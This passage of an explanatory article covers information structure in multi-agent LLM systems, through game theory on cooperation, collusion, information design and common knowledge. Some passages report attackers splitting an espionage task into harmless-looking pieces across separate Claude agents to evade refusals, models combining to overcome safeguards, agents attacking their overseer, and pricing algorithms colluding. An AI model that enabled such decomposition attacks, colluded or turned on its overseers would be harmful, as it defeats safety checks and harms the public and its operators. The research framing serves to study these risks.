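# How Information Structure Shapes Cooperation, Manipulation and Coordination Among AI Agents

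## Agents, games and the claim that information shapes behaviour

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that act in a shared setting and affect one another's results. The group's information structure is what each agent observes, remembers, and can know about what the others know. Economists and computer scientists have studied such structures for decades, and in the last few years researchers have begun to test them on agents that run on large language models. The question is how much of the group's behaviour is determined by the information structure rather than by the agents themselves or the rules their developers give them.

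One small experiment isolates the effect of sharing information. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of an arithmetic problem, so that neither could finish it alone. No prompt mentioned any other agent. When two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept their notes in a common store, both reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. When each agent had its own store, with the same prompts and commands, they never did. A second researcher rebuilt the set-up from a written protocol and counted 47 successful runs with the common store and none with separate stores.

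### What an agent has to go on

A language model takes a text and produces a continuation. An agent runs such a model in a loop. Software assembles a text, the model answers with an action (search for something, write a file, send a message), and the software carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next step. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) list memory, planning, tool use and action modules as the usual additions to the model. They compare the model to a brain, which makes behaviour possible without determining it.

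The model's context is the text it receives at one step. The model can draw only on this text and what it learned in training. A person in a laboratory game can glance across the room or recognise a face from last week. A language-model agent has no such extra source of information unless somebody built one, and anything it learns about the other players during a run has to arrive in its context.

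Information can reach an agent by several routes. The opening instructions may mention that there are two other players, or that the partner is a copy of the same model. The prompt may also include a history of earlier play. In the repeated games of *The Memory Curse* (2026), each prompt listed recent rounds, with the players' moves and payoffs, and the experimenters set the length of that list anywhere from 0 to 80 rounds. At 0 rounds, an agent had no record of its partner's earlier moves. Software can also copy one agent's messages into another's context. A less obvious route is a store that several agents can read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues, which one agent can change as it works and another can read later, without either addressing the other.

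Language-model agents are convenient subjects because an experimenter can delete one line about the partner and leave everything else unchanged, including the model's weights. Nobody can do this with people. But Zhang and colleagues note that different models' strategic choices vary with context and are sensitive to the prompt, so an edit meant to remove only a piece of information may have other effects too.

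### Four games

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number measuring how good the outcome is for that player. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of this table, player A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
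| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so two players who each maximise their own payoff will both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium: a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Formally, $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$,

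$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*),$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff to player $i$ and $s_{-i}^*$ stands for what everybody else does. A player who leaves mutual defection alone drops from 1 to 0. A player who leaves mutual cooperation alone rises from 3 to 5, so mutual cooperation fails the test.

In a single round, seeing B's move first gives A no reason to cooperate, because A does better by defecting whatever B chose. When the game is repeated, a player can use tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move, but only if it can see the previous round. Anyone who defects against such a player faces a defection in the next round.

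In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much of its money to put into a common pool, which the organiser multiplies and then divides equally among all members. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses ten agents and a multiplier of 3, so each token paid in returns 3 tokens to the group but only 0.3 to the agent that paid it. Each agent therefore earns the most by paying in nothing, but if they all do so, they all earn less than if everyone had paid in.

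In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can only catch together, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares, so each hunter has to guess what the other will do.

In a congestion game, each player picks one of several resources, such as two roads into a town, and the payoff from using a resource falls as more players pick it. The players want to spread out, but identical agents with identical information have no basis for deciding who should take which road.

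The effect of information depends on which of these games the agents are playing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that agents with the same preferences and a way to communicate can coordinate easily if one announces its action and the rest follow, because the announcer has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. A single message can settle which side of the road to drive on, for example. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the announcement "I will cooperate" is not credible, since a player who meant to defect would send the same one. Results on language models roughly fit this pattern. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports high cooperation in the stag hunt before the experimenters gave the agents any signal about how similar their partners were, and found the public-goods game the hardest of its cooperation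 problems.

### Cooperation, coordination, collusion, manipulation

Agents coordinate when their actions fit together, whether or not their interests conflict and whether or not anyone intends it. An agent cooperates when it acts for a joint benefit even though it could gain, or would lose nothing, by not doing so. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates the difference with drivers, who coordinate by settling on the left or the right side of the road and cooperate by staying on that side behind a slow lorry when pulling out would save a minute.

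Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms outsiders or defeats the purpose of those who deployed them. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. The algorithms used data about competitors, and such programs can learn to keep prices high together without any developer intending it.

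An agent manipulates another when it changes the other's action to its own advantage by giving false or selective information, or by withholding information. For example, a man selling a used car knows the gearbox is failing but says nothing about it, and has the engine polished. The buyer then pays more than the car is worth.

Observers confuse coordination with cooperation because they see only behaviour, which can be identical in both cases. Someone watching two cars keep to the left cannot tell whether the drivers are resisting a temptation to do otherwise or have none. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) attributes the mistake to observers, who infer shared intent from actions that fit together well, and then moral alignment from shared intent. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Some researchers call agents cooperative if they share information, others if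 they have a common payoff function, and in the prisoner's dilemma even a fixed rule "cooperates" when it picks the cooperative move. Agents with a common payoff function have no temptation to defect, so their smooth teamwork is poor evidence of how they would behave if their interests diverged.

The shared-store experiment has the same ambiguity. The agents used each other's notes, but the prompt had presented the store as an aid to the agent's own work. Abrahamsson and colleagues state that none of their counts measures whether an agent wrote a note for someone else.

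### The claim in a strong and a weak form

Most work on making AI systems behave well concerns the single agent. In rule-based alignment, developers reward each model in training for some kinds of answer and penalise others, write principles for it to follow, and put instructions at the top of its context. These methods change how an agent responds to what it reads, but they do not by themselves give it new information about other agents.

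A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how agents can fail to coordinate even when each has learned a good rule. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Neither specialised model could find out, before it had to move, that the other had learned a different rule.

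Malicious users can exploit the same gap. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson recalled a hacking group that had used Anthropic's model Claude to break an espionage campaign into pieces, and had then given the pieces to separate Claude agents. An agent trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse only those it can recognise as harmful, and each piece looked harmless. Anderson argues more generally that the safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to the group. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that alignment training on individual agents may not always transfer to a cooperative team.

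Cases like these suggest that information structure shapes behaviour, a claim that has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that what agents can see, remember and know about one another determines their collective behaviour, more or less regardless of each agent's instructions. The weak form is that this structure matters alongside the model and its instructions.

If the strong form of the claim is true, rewriting the instructions or swapping the model should barely change the group's behaviour. The weak form requires only that changing the information structure has some effect when the model and instructions stay the same, which the shared-store experiment establishes for one setting.

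The same experiment is hard to reconcile with the strong form. With a common store and identical prompts, Abrahamsson and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 2 of 50. Deleting a single clause, which told the agents to check their workspace again before submitting, cut GPT-6 Astra's total from 50 runs to 1. A defender of the strong form can reply that the clause worked through information, since without it the agents didn't look at the store again after the partner had written. That seems a fair reply about the clause, but it doesn't explain the difference between the models, which arose mainly because Claude Sonnet 5 agents seldom wrote their results down.

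So the strong form is probably false as a universal law. But it could still be true that in many settings information structure accounts for more of the variation in behaviour than the rules do, and that a designer with limited effort should focus on the information structure.

### Where the work comes from

Some of the theory comes from economics and distributed computing, where it was developed for purposes other than studying language models. In economics, team theory deals with groups whose members want the same thing but have different information. In distributed computing, researchers had to work out what separate machines can agree on when each has only the messages it receives.

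In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published the report by Hammond and colleagues, which brings much of this together. The report sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors behind these failures, which are mechanisms that can operate largely regardless of the agents' exact incentives.

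| Risk factor | Mechanism | A case that Hammond and colleagues give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | Agents that learn to manipulate financial markets |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections greatly change the group | Attacks that spread from one language-model agent to another |
| Selection pressures | Training and market choice favour undesirable behaviour | Cooperation that fails to evolve among language-model agents |
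| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in feedback loops | The Flash Crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make dangerous ones | Automated deterrence |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or capabilities that its members lack | Several safe models that together overcome safeguards |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new routes of attack | Agents that attack their overseer unprompted |

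Information asymmetry, in this list, means that interacting agents hold different levels of information relevant to a joint action, which is narrower than information structure. Two agents with equally short memories have no asymmetry between them, and neither do two agents that both know a fact without knowing that the other knows it, but either pair may still fail at the joint action. The table lists some parts of information structure under other headings, such as who hears from whom (network effects) and who can verify a promise (commitment and trust).

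Hammond and colleagues do not rank the seven categories, and they stress that the categories overlap and leave things out. The taxonomy therefore supports the weak form of the claim but does not address the strong one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's later call for research proposals, *The Science of Agent Networks*, also assumes the weak form. It asks for work on how the properties of individual agents shape what a population does, and equally on the structure of the network that connects them.

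This research has no founding text or agreed method, and many of the results that bear on the claim come from people who set out to measure something else. Terms also vary between papers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen use "incentive alignment" for contracts and payments that make an agent's interest coincide with the group's, whereas AI safety researchers mostly use "alignment" for getting a system to act as its developers or users intend. "Incentive match" is a clearer name for the economists' idea, because agents can have matching incentives and still be badly aligned in the safety researchers' sense, as two colluding pricing algorithms are.

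## What an information structure is, and when more information harms a group

In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) split a game with uncertain payoffs into a basic game and an information structure. The basic game, $G$, contains the players, their possible actions, and a set $\Theta$ of possible states of the world. A state $\theta$ is anything that affects payoffs but that no player chooses, such as whether a program contains a fault. The basic game also includes a prior $\psi$, the probability of each state before anybody learns anything, and each player's payoff $u_i(a,\theta)$ for every combination of actions $a$ in every state.

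The information structure, $S$, covers what the players learn before they act. Each player $i$ receives a signal $t_i$ from a set $T_i$, and a rule $\pi$ gives the probability of every combination of signals in each state:

$$S=\big((T_i)_{i=1}^{I},\,\pi\big),\qquad \pi:\Theta\to\Delta(T_1\times\dots\times T_I),$$

where $I$ is the number of players and $\Delta$ stands for the probability distributions over combinations of signals.

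The rule has to cover combinations of signals, because players care about what the others have learned. Suppose two agents must repair a website. The fault is equally likely to be in the database or the network, and the repair succeeds only if both agents work on the faulty part. Each reads a log that points to the right part 80% of the time. If they read the same log, they always choose the same part, and the repair succeeds 80% of the time. If they read separate logs with independent errors, both choose the right part only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Each agent knows the same amount about the fault either way, but with separate logs it can be only 68% sure that the other's log points to the same part as its own.

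Together, $G$ and $S$ make up a Bayesian game, a kind of model that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and 1968. A strategy $s_i$ in such a game assigns an action to every signal the player might receive. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no player, whatever its signal, expects to gain by choosing another action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i^*(t_i),s_{-i}^*(t_{-i}),\theta)\mid t_i\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a_i,s_{-i}^*(t_{-i}),\theta)\mid t_i\big]\quad\text{for all } i,\,t_i,\,a_i.$$

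The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the player's own probabilities. The player calculates these from $\psi$, $\pi$ and its signal using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In a Bayesian game, each player's beliefs about the other's signal, about the other's beliefs, and so on also follow from $\psi$ and $\pi$, provided that every player knows both.

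### Incomplete and imperfect information

A player has incomplete information if it doesn't know something about the game itself, such as another player's payoffs. It has imperfect information if it doesn't see every earlier move. Chess players have complete and perfect information. Poker players know the rules and what everybody wants but don't see every card dealt, so their information is complete but imperfect. When two companies haggle through open offers, each sees every move but doesn't know the other's limit, so their information is perfect but incomplete.

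Game theorists use information sets to represent what a player cannot see. An information set is a collection of situations that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move, so its strategy must treat them all alike. Harsanyi used the same device for incomplete information. In his model, chance moves first and assigns each player a type, which includes its payoffs and beliefs, and each player sees only its own type. Not knowing what another player wants is then a case of not having seen an earlier move.

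The distinction still matters to anyone building a system of agents. A record of past rounds reduces imperfect information, but it doesn't include the partner's goals. The agent has to infer those from the record, or the builder has to supply them.

### A team of four agents

In a language-model system, an agent's signal is its context, and the software that assembles contexts implements $\pi$. All histories that produce the same context form one information set, because the model responds to each with the same probabilities.

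*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) makes the information structure explicit in its prompts. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, received the same rules and payoffs. Each round, an agent also received its own past actions and results, a question, and an information block. The block either listed the past actions of particular agents or stated that no additional information was available. An agent could learn what any particular other agent had done only from this block.

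Most working systems are less uniform. The table describes an imaginary team that maintains a company's website.

| Agent | Starts with | Sees the actions of | History it keeps | Can read | Can write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Client's request and budget | Coder, tester, reviewer | All rounds | Task list, test log | Task list |
| Coder | Coding rules | Tester | Last 5 rounds | Task list, code | Code |
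| Tester | List of known faults | Coder | Last round | Code, test log | Test log |
| Reviewer | Release rules | Nobody | None | Code, test log | Release file |

Only the planner knows the budget, so the other three have incomplete information about what the client would count as a good result. The reviewer's information is also extremely imperfect, because it sees nobody's moves and cannot reread its own decisions. If the coder resubmits the same code the reviewer rejected yesterday, and the test log hasn't changed, the reviewer's context is the same as yesterday's, so it cannot be stricter with a coder that keeps resubmitting.

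The coder sees the tester's reports as they come in but cannot open the test log. After five rounds, a report drops out of the coder's context, and the coder may reintroduce a bug it had already fixed. A longer history or permission to read the log would prevent this.

The table doesn't show whether the agents know what is in it, such as whether the coder knows that the reviewer keeps no history. In the formal theory every player knows $\pi$, but a language-model agent knows how its team works only if its context or training includes that information. A full description of the information structure would therefore also list what each agent's context contains about the other rows. It would have to cover time too, because Bergemann and Morris's definition is for a single round, while the code that the coder writes in one round is part of what the reviewer reads in the next.

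### Why a single decision-maker cannot lose

Free information never harms a rational agent acting alone. One source of information is a garbling of another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce its signals by adding noise to the other's. The statistician David Blackwell proved the standard result, which is that one source is at least as good as a second in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

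If a faulty cable reverses a quarter of the answers from the log that is right 80% of the time, the garbled log is right in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of cases. An agent with the original log could reverse a quarter of the answers itself, so it can always do at least as well as an agent with the garbled one.

The proof is shortest when the comparison is between having a signal and having none:

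$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid t]\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)].$$

The left side applies when the agent picks its action after seeing the signal, and the right side when it picks one action in advance. The agent can always ignore the signal and take the action that is best on the right, so the left side cannot be smaller.

In a game, an agent's payoff also depends on what the others do, and they may act differently once they have the information or know that the agent has it. The agent can still ignore its signal, but doing so no longer restores the original situation. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) says that Blackwell's result might fail in two ways, when there are several players or when rationality is imperfect. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) note in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*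 that no ordering like Blackwell's is possible for games in general, because additional information can help or hurt a player by shifting the equilibrium.

Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception because a player can safely ignore extra information. It can choose a strategy that guarantees it a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent reacts to the player's being better informed. Secret information is also safe, at least in a single round, because the others can't react to it if they don't know that the player has learned something.

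More information is also fairly safe for agents that want the same thing. *Positive value of information in games* shows that everybody benefits from more information in games where, with the better information, one outcome is best for all players at once. That outcome is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. Games in which all agents have the same payoff function meet this condition. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach the best equilibrium. In a stag hunt, for example, two fully informed hunters may still both hunt hares, even though both would do better hunting the stag together.

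### Information that destroys insurance

The simplest example of harm involves two agents and no mistakes by either. One of them will receive 100 and the other 0, at even odds. Each values an amount $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$, which means that each dislikes risk: the step from 0 to 50 is worth more to it than the step from 50 to 100. Without insurance, each expects

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{100}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0}=5.$$

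If they agree beforehand to split the money, each gets 50 for certain, which is worth $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. Both prefer this, so both sign.

Now suppose somebody announces who will receive the 100 before the agents can sign. The lucky agent has no reason to share, so it won't sign. Before anyone knows whom the announcement will name, each agent's expected utility is therefore back to 5, the same as from a certain payment of 25. The announcement costs each agent the equivalent of 25, although the total amount of money is the same. The agents can't avoid this loss by agreeing to ignore the news, because the lucky one wouldn't want to ignore it. An announcement made after they had signed would do no harm.

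If only one agent learns the outcome and the other doesn't suspect it, the informed agent signs when it is due to receive 0 and refuses when it is due to receive 100. Its expected utility rises to 8.54, and the other's drops to 3.54. So each agent has a reason to find out early, even though both would be better off if neither could.

Economists call the loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect, after *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971). The paper's main model is an economy of identical people who own corn now and will own more or less of it later, depending on which of two states occurs. If only one person learns the future state, they can trade at the old prices and raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they also speculate on the coming price change. If everyone learns it, prices move but expected utility stays at 9.54, because identical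 people have nothing to trade with one another and so nobody's consumption changes.

Public foreknowledge is thus worthless in that model, but not harmful. It does harm when people's fortunes differ and they would have insured one another, as in the example of the two agents. If people can produce as well as trade, public foreknowledge can be useful. Hirshleifer let each person invest some present corn for one of the two future states, and with public news, everyone invested for the state that would actually occur. *The Two Faces of Information* combines these effects in one model, where public information helps people adjust to shocks on their own but weakens the insurance they can get from one another. If that mutual insurance is the better protection, even free and accurate public information makes society worse off.

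Software agents could lose out in the same way. If two agents would gain by agreeing to pool their computing time, a dashboard that showed whose job would be heavy could prevent the agreement.

### Signals that everybody overweights

Public information can also do harm when there is nothing to insure. In *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), a large number of agents each choose a number $a_i$. Each wants its number to be close to the true state $\theta$ and also close to the numbers the others choose. The payoff is

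$$u_i=-(1-r)(a_i-\theta)^2-r(L_i-\bar L),$$

where $L_i$ is the average squared distance between $i$'s number and everybody else's, $\bar L$ is the average of $L_i$ over the group, and $r$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others. Because the formula subtracts $\bar L$, one agent's gain from matching is another's loss. The group as a whole benefits only when the numbers are close to $\theta$.

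Every agent sees the same public signal $y$, and each also sees a private signal $x_i$. Both equal $\theta$ plus independent random noise. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise; call it $\alpha$ for the public signal and $\beta$ for the private ones. An agent that cared only about $\theta$ would weight the two signals in proportion to their precision. In the game's only equilibrium, however, each agent chooses

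$$a_i=\frac{\alpha y+\beta(1-r)x_i}{\alpha+\beta(1-r)}.$$

The factor $1-r$ shrinks the weight on the private signal. An agent guessing what the others will do knows that they have seen $y$ but not its own $x_i$, so $y$ is the better guide to their behaviour. Every agent rationally reasons this way, so they all give $y$ more weight than its accuracy justifies, and any error in $y$ affects everyone's choice.

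The group's average squared error in equilibrium is

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta(1-r)^2}{[\alpha+\beta(1-r)]^2}.$$

The next table gives this error for $r=0.75$ and a private precision of 1.

| Precision of public signal | Weight that accuracy alone would justify | Weight agents give it | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
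| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

A poor public signal makes the group a third less accurate than no public signal at all, and a good one helps. More exactly, a small improvement in the public signal lowers welfare if and only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}<(2r-1)(1-r).$$

More precise private signals always help. More precise public signals always help too if the agents have no private ones.

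Many readers took the result as a warning against openness by central banks, but Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the article, argued that it supports openness. The right-hand side of the condition is positive only if $r$ lies between 1/2 and 1, and its maximum is 1/8, at $r=3/4$. So extra precision in the public signal does harm only if the agents care more about matching one another than about being right, and the public noise has more than eight times the variance of the private noise. Svensson found this implausible for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private agent does. He also found that having a public signal is better than having none whenever $\alpha>\beta(2r-1)$, which always holds if the two kinds of signal are equally precise.

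Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply of the same title, but pointed out that the threshold $\beta(2r-1)$ is close to $\beta$ when $r$ is close to 1. They also considered errors that are not independent. In their example, the private signals of two agents share part of their error. The central bank can publish a rough signal with errors of its own, or a more precise one that contains some of the shared error. If the two error sources in the bank's data are equally large, the more precise signal has half the variance, yet by their formula publishing it raises the expected squared error from 0.347 to 0.389. Svensson answered in a footnote that the shared error should be only half as large, since a bank could average the private signals itself. The same formula then gives 0.2, so publishing the more precise signal is clearly better.

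James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, added that central banks also act on the economy directly, and found that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's conclusion.

Svensson seems to be right about the original model, but part of his case depends on facts about central banks. In a team of agents, the public signal may be a hasty note that one agent left on a shared board, without the research that supports a central bank's announcements. The limit of 1/8 still applies if errors are independent. But if the agents are copies of one model, they are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the example with shared errors may fit them better.

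How the group's answers are used also matters. Suppose a user averages the answers of ten agents and cares only about the average. The errors in the agents' private signals partly cancel out, but the error in the public signal does not, because all the agents share it. Morris and Shin's formula for this case implies that, with equally precise signals, each agent should give its private signal a weight of 10/11, compared with 1/2 if the user wanted each answer to be as accurate as possible. Any pull towards agreement therefore does more harm when only the average matters.

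Morris and Shin show that the bias reverses when agents want to differ from one another, as in a congestion game. The agents then give their private signals too much weight. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) extends the analysis to a broad class of games and confirms that when agents want to match one another, their actions are more sensitive to public information, which makes the group's total behaviour more volatile.

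### Choosing the signals

If information can help or harm a group, whoever controls it can steer the group. Information design is the study of how to choose players' signals while their available actions and payoffs stay fixed. In Bergemann and Morris's account, the designer first commits to a rule for sending messages. The state then occurs, and the players receive their messages and choose how to act. The designer cannot force or pay them to do anything. If there is only one player and the designer can base its messages on facts the player doesn't know, the problem is called Bayesian persuasion.

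Any message leads the player to some action, so the designer loses nothing by simply recommending an action. The recommendation has to be one that the player would want to follow. For players with no information of their own, and a rule $\sigma$ that gives the probability of each set of recommendations in each state, the condition is

$$\sum_{a_{-i},\,\theta}\psi(\theta)\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid\theta)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

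for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$. The player must expect to do at least as well by obeying as by doing anything else, given what the recommendation itself reveals.

Suppose ten agents must each send a job to one of two servers, and each server slows down as more jobs arrive. A designer privately recommends one server to five agents and the other to the rest. Each agent does best to follow its recommendation if the other nine do, because switching would make its job the sixth on the other server. The recommendations keep the agents from crowding onto one server by chance, without making either server faster.

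Bergemann and Morris find that the designer often does best by blurring or withholding some information. In the insurance example, a designer who wants to help both agents would keep the outcome secret until they had signed. They also find that a designer has less influence over players who already know a lot. Public messages work best when the designer wants the players' actions to be perfectly correlated, and private messages are better otherwise.

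The standard theory assumes that the designer can commit to a rule in advance. The operator of a language-model system can do this more easily than a politician or a seller, because it writes the code that assembles the agents' contexts before the run begins. The theory also lets the designer pick the equilibrium when there are several, but an operator has to accept whatever its agents settle on. Bergemann and Morris describe a more cautious version in which the designer plans for the worst equilibrium. Ilami and Heydari treat the operator as an information architect who controls who observes whom but not the payoffs. In their public-goods game, the group did best when no agent could observe any other.

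Information design is useful even when no one is designing the information structure. An analyst can use it to work out every outcome that some information structure could produce in a given game, which shows how much information could matter there. It matters a great deal in the game with two servers, but not in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, where rational players defect whatever else they know. The strong form of the claim about information structure therefore cannot hold for every game, even in theory.

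### Agents that are not Bayesian

All of these results assume that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Language models don't necessarily do either. A Bayesian would respond the same way to two prompts that give the same facts in different words, but a language model's response can depend on the wording. The results also assume that players start from a common prior. Copies of one model may have something like it from their training, but agents built on different models may not.

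The theory can also represent differences between AI models only as differences in payoffs or beliefs. A model of two ideal Bayesians with the same payoffs and prior would not predict the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 agents in the shared-store experiment. Ilami and Heydari use a simpler model, in which each agent drifts towards the average action of the agents it observes.

More information can hurt a language model even when it is acting alone, despite Blackwell's theorem. The proof assumes an agent that can ignore useless information, but a language model may change its answer because of an irrelevant line in its context. If a group does worse after its members receive more information, the members may have reacted to one another as the theory predicts, or each may have handled the longer text badly. An experimenter can check by giving the same additional text to a single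 agent whose payoff doesn't depend on anyone else. If that agent also does worse, at least part of the harm to the group didn't come from its members reacting to one another.

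## Common knowledge, and knowing who the others are

Every member of a group can know a fact without the fact being common knowledge. For common knowledge, everyone must know it, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If $E\varphi$ means that everyone in the group knows $\varphi$, common knowledge $C\varphi$ is the conjunction of all the levels, as in the University of Washington's *Knowledge*, a set of course notes on distributed systems:

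$$C\varphi\ \equiv\ E\varphi\wedge EE\varphi\wedge EEE\varphi\wedge\dots$$

The muddy children puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Ann, Ben and Cal all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own. A teacher says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, then asks several times whether anyone knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly and answer honestly and simultaneously. They all say no the first two times and yes the third time. Without the announcement, they would say no every time.

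Oddly, the announcement tells the children something new, even though each could already see two muddy foreheads. Each also knew that the others knew somebody was muddy, since Ann, for example, could see that Ben was looking at Cal's mud. But Ann didn't know that Ben knew that Cal knew somebody was muddy. She thought she might be clean. If she were, Ben would see mud only on Cal and would think that he might be clean too. If Ann and Ben were both clean, Cal would see no mud.

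With three children, there are eight possible patterns of muddy and clean foreheads. The announcement publicly rules out the pattern with no mud, which leaves seven. If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean foreheads and say yes at once, so the first round of noes rules out the three patterns with exactly one muddy child. The second round rules out the three patterns with exactly two muddy children in the same way. Only the pattern with three muddy children is left, so all three know they are muddy. Without the announcement, the first round of noes would rule out nothing, because even a child who saw two clean foreheads would have to say no.

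The teacher could not get the same result by whispering the sentence to each child in private. Each child would hear something it already knew, and nobody would learn that the others had heard it.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Agents without a teacher might try to create common knowledge by exchanging messages. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send.

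General A sends the message "attack at dawn". It reaches General B, but A doesn't know this and so won't attack. B realises that A is unsure and sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A would have to acknowledge that too. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of deliveries can produce it.

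In 1990, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses published a proof that messages cannot create common knowledge if delivery isn't guaranteed. They also showed that agents need common knowledge to be sure of acting simultaneously. For the generals, the argument is by contradiction. Suppose they had a rule under which they sometimes attack, always together, and never attack if no message gets through. Of the cases in which they attack, consider one with the fewest deliveries. If the enemy had caught the last messenger who got through, and every later one, the sender of that last message would notice no difference and would still attack. Since the generals always attack together, the other would attack too. They would then have attacked after one delivery fewer than the minimum, which is impossible.

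The proof assumes that neither general may ever attack alone. It doesn't apply if every message is certain to arrive at a known time. Most real systems tolerate a small risk of failure, so the harm that a small risk can do matters more for them.

### The electronic mail game

According to Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), a lack of common knowledge can do a lot of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives a version with two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose A or B. They want to choose A together in state 1 and B together in state 2. A player who chooses B alone loses 4 in either state. Lizzi's payoff is listed first.

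| Lizzi, Joanna | State 1 (probability 0.51) | State 2 (probability 0.49) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |
| B, A | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only Lizzi learns the state. In state 2, her computer automatically sends Joanna an email. Joanna's computer confirms receipt, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the computers send about a hundred messages on average.

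In state 1 Lizzi plays A, since B can never earn her more. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the state is 1 (prior probability 0.51) or the state is 2 and the first email was lost (prior probability 0.0049), so state 1 is about 99% likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that Joanna does better with A whatever Lizzi would do in state 2. With these numbers, A earns Joanna at least 1.98 on average, and B loses her at least 3.94.

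Suppose instead that the state is 2 and Lizzi's computer has sent one email but received no confirmation. Either her email disappeared, or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation disappeared. The probability of the first explanation is

$$z=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

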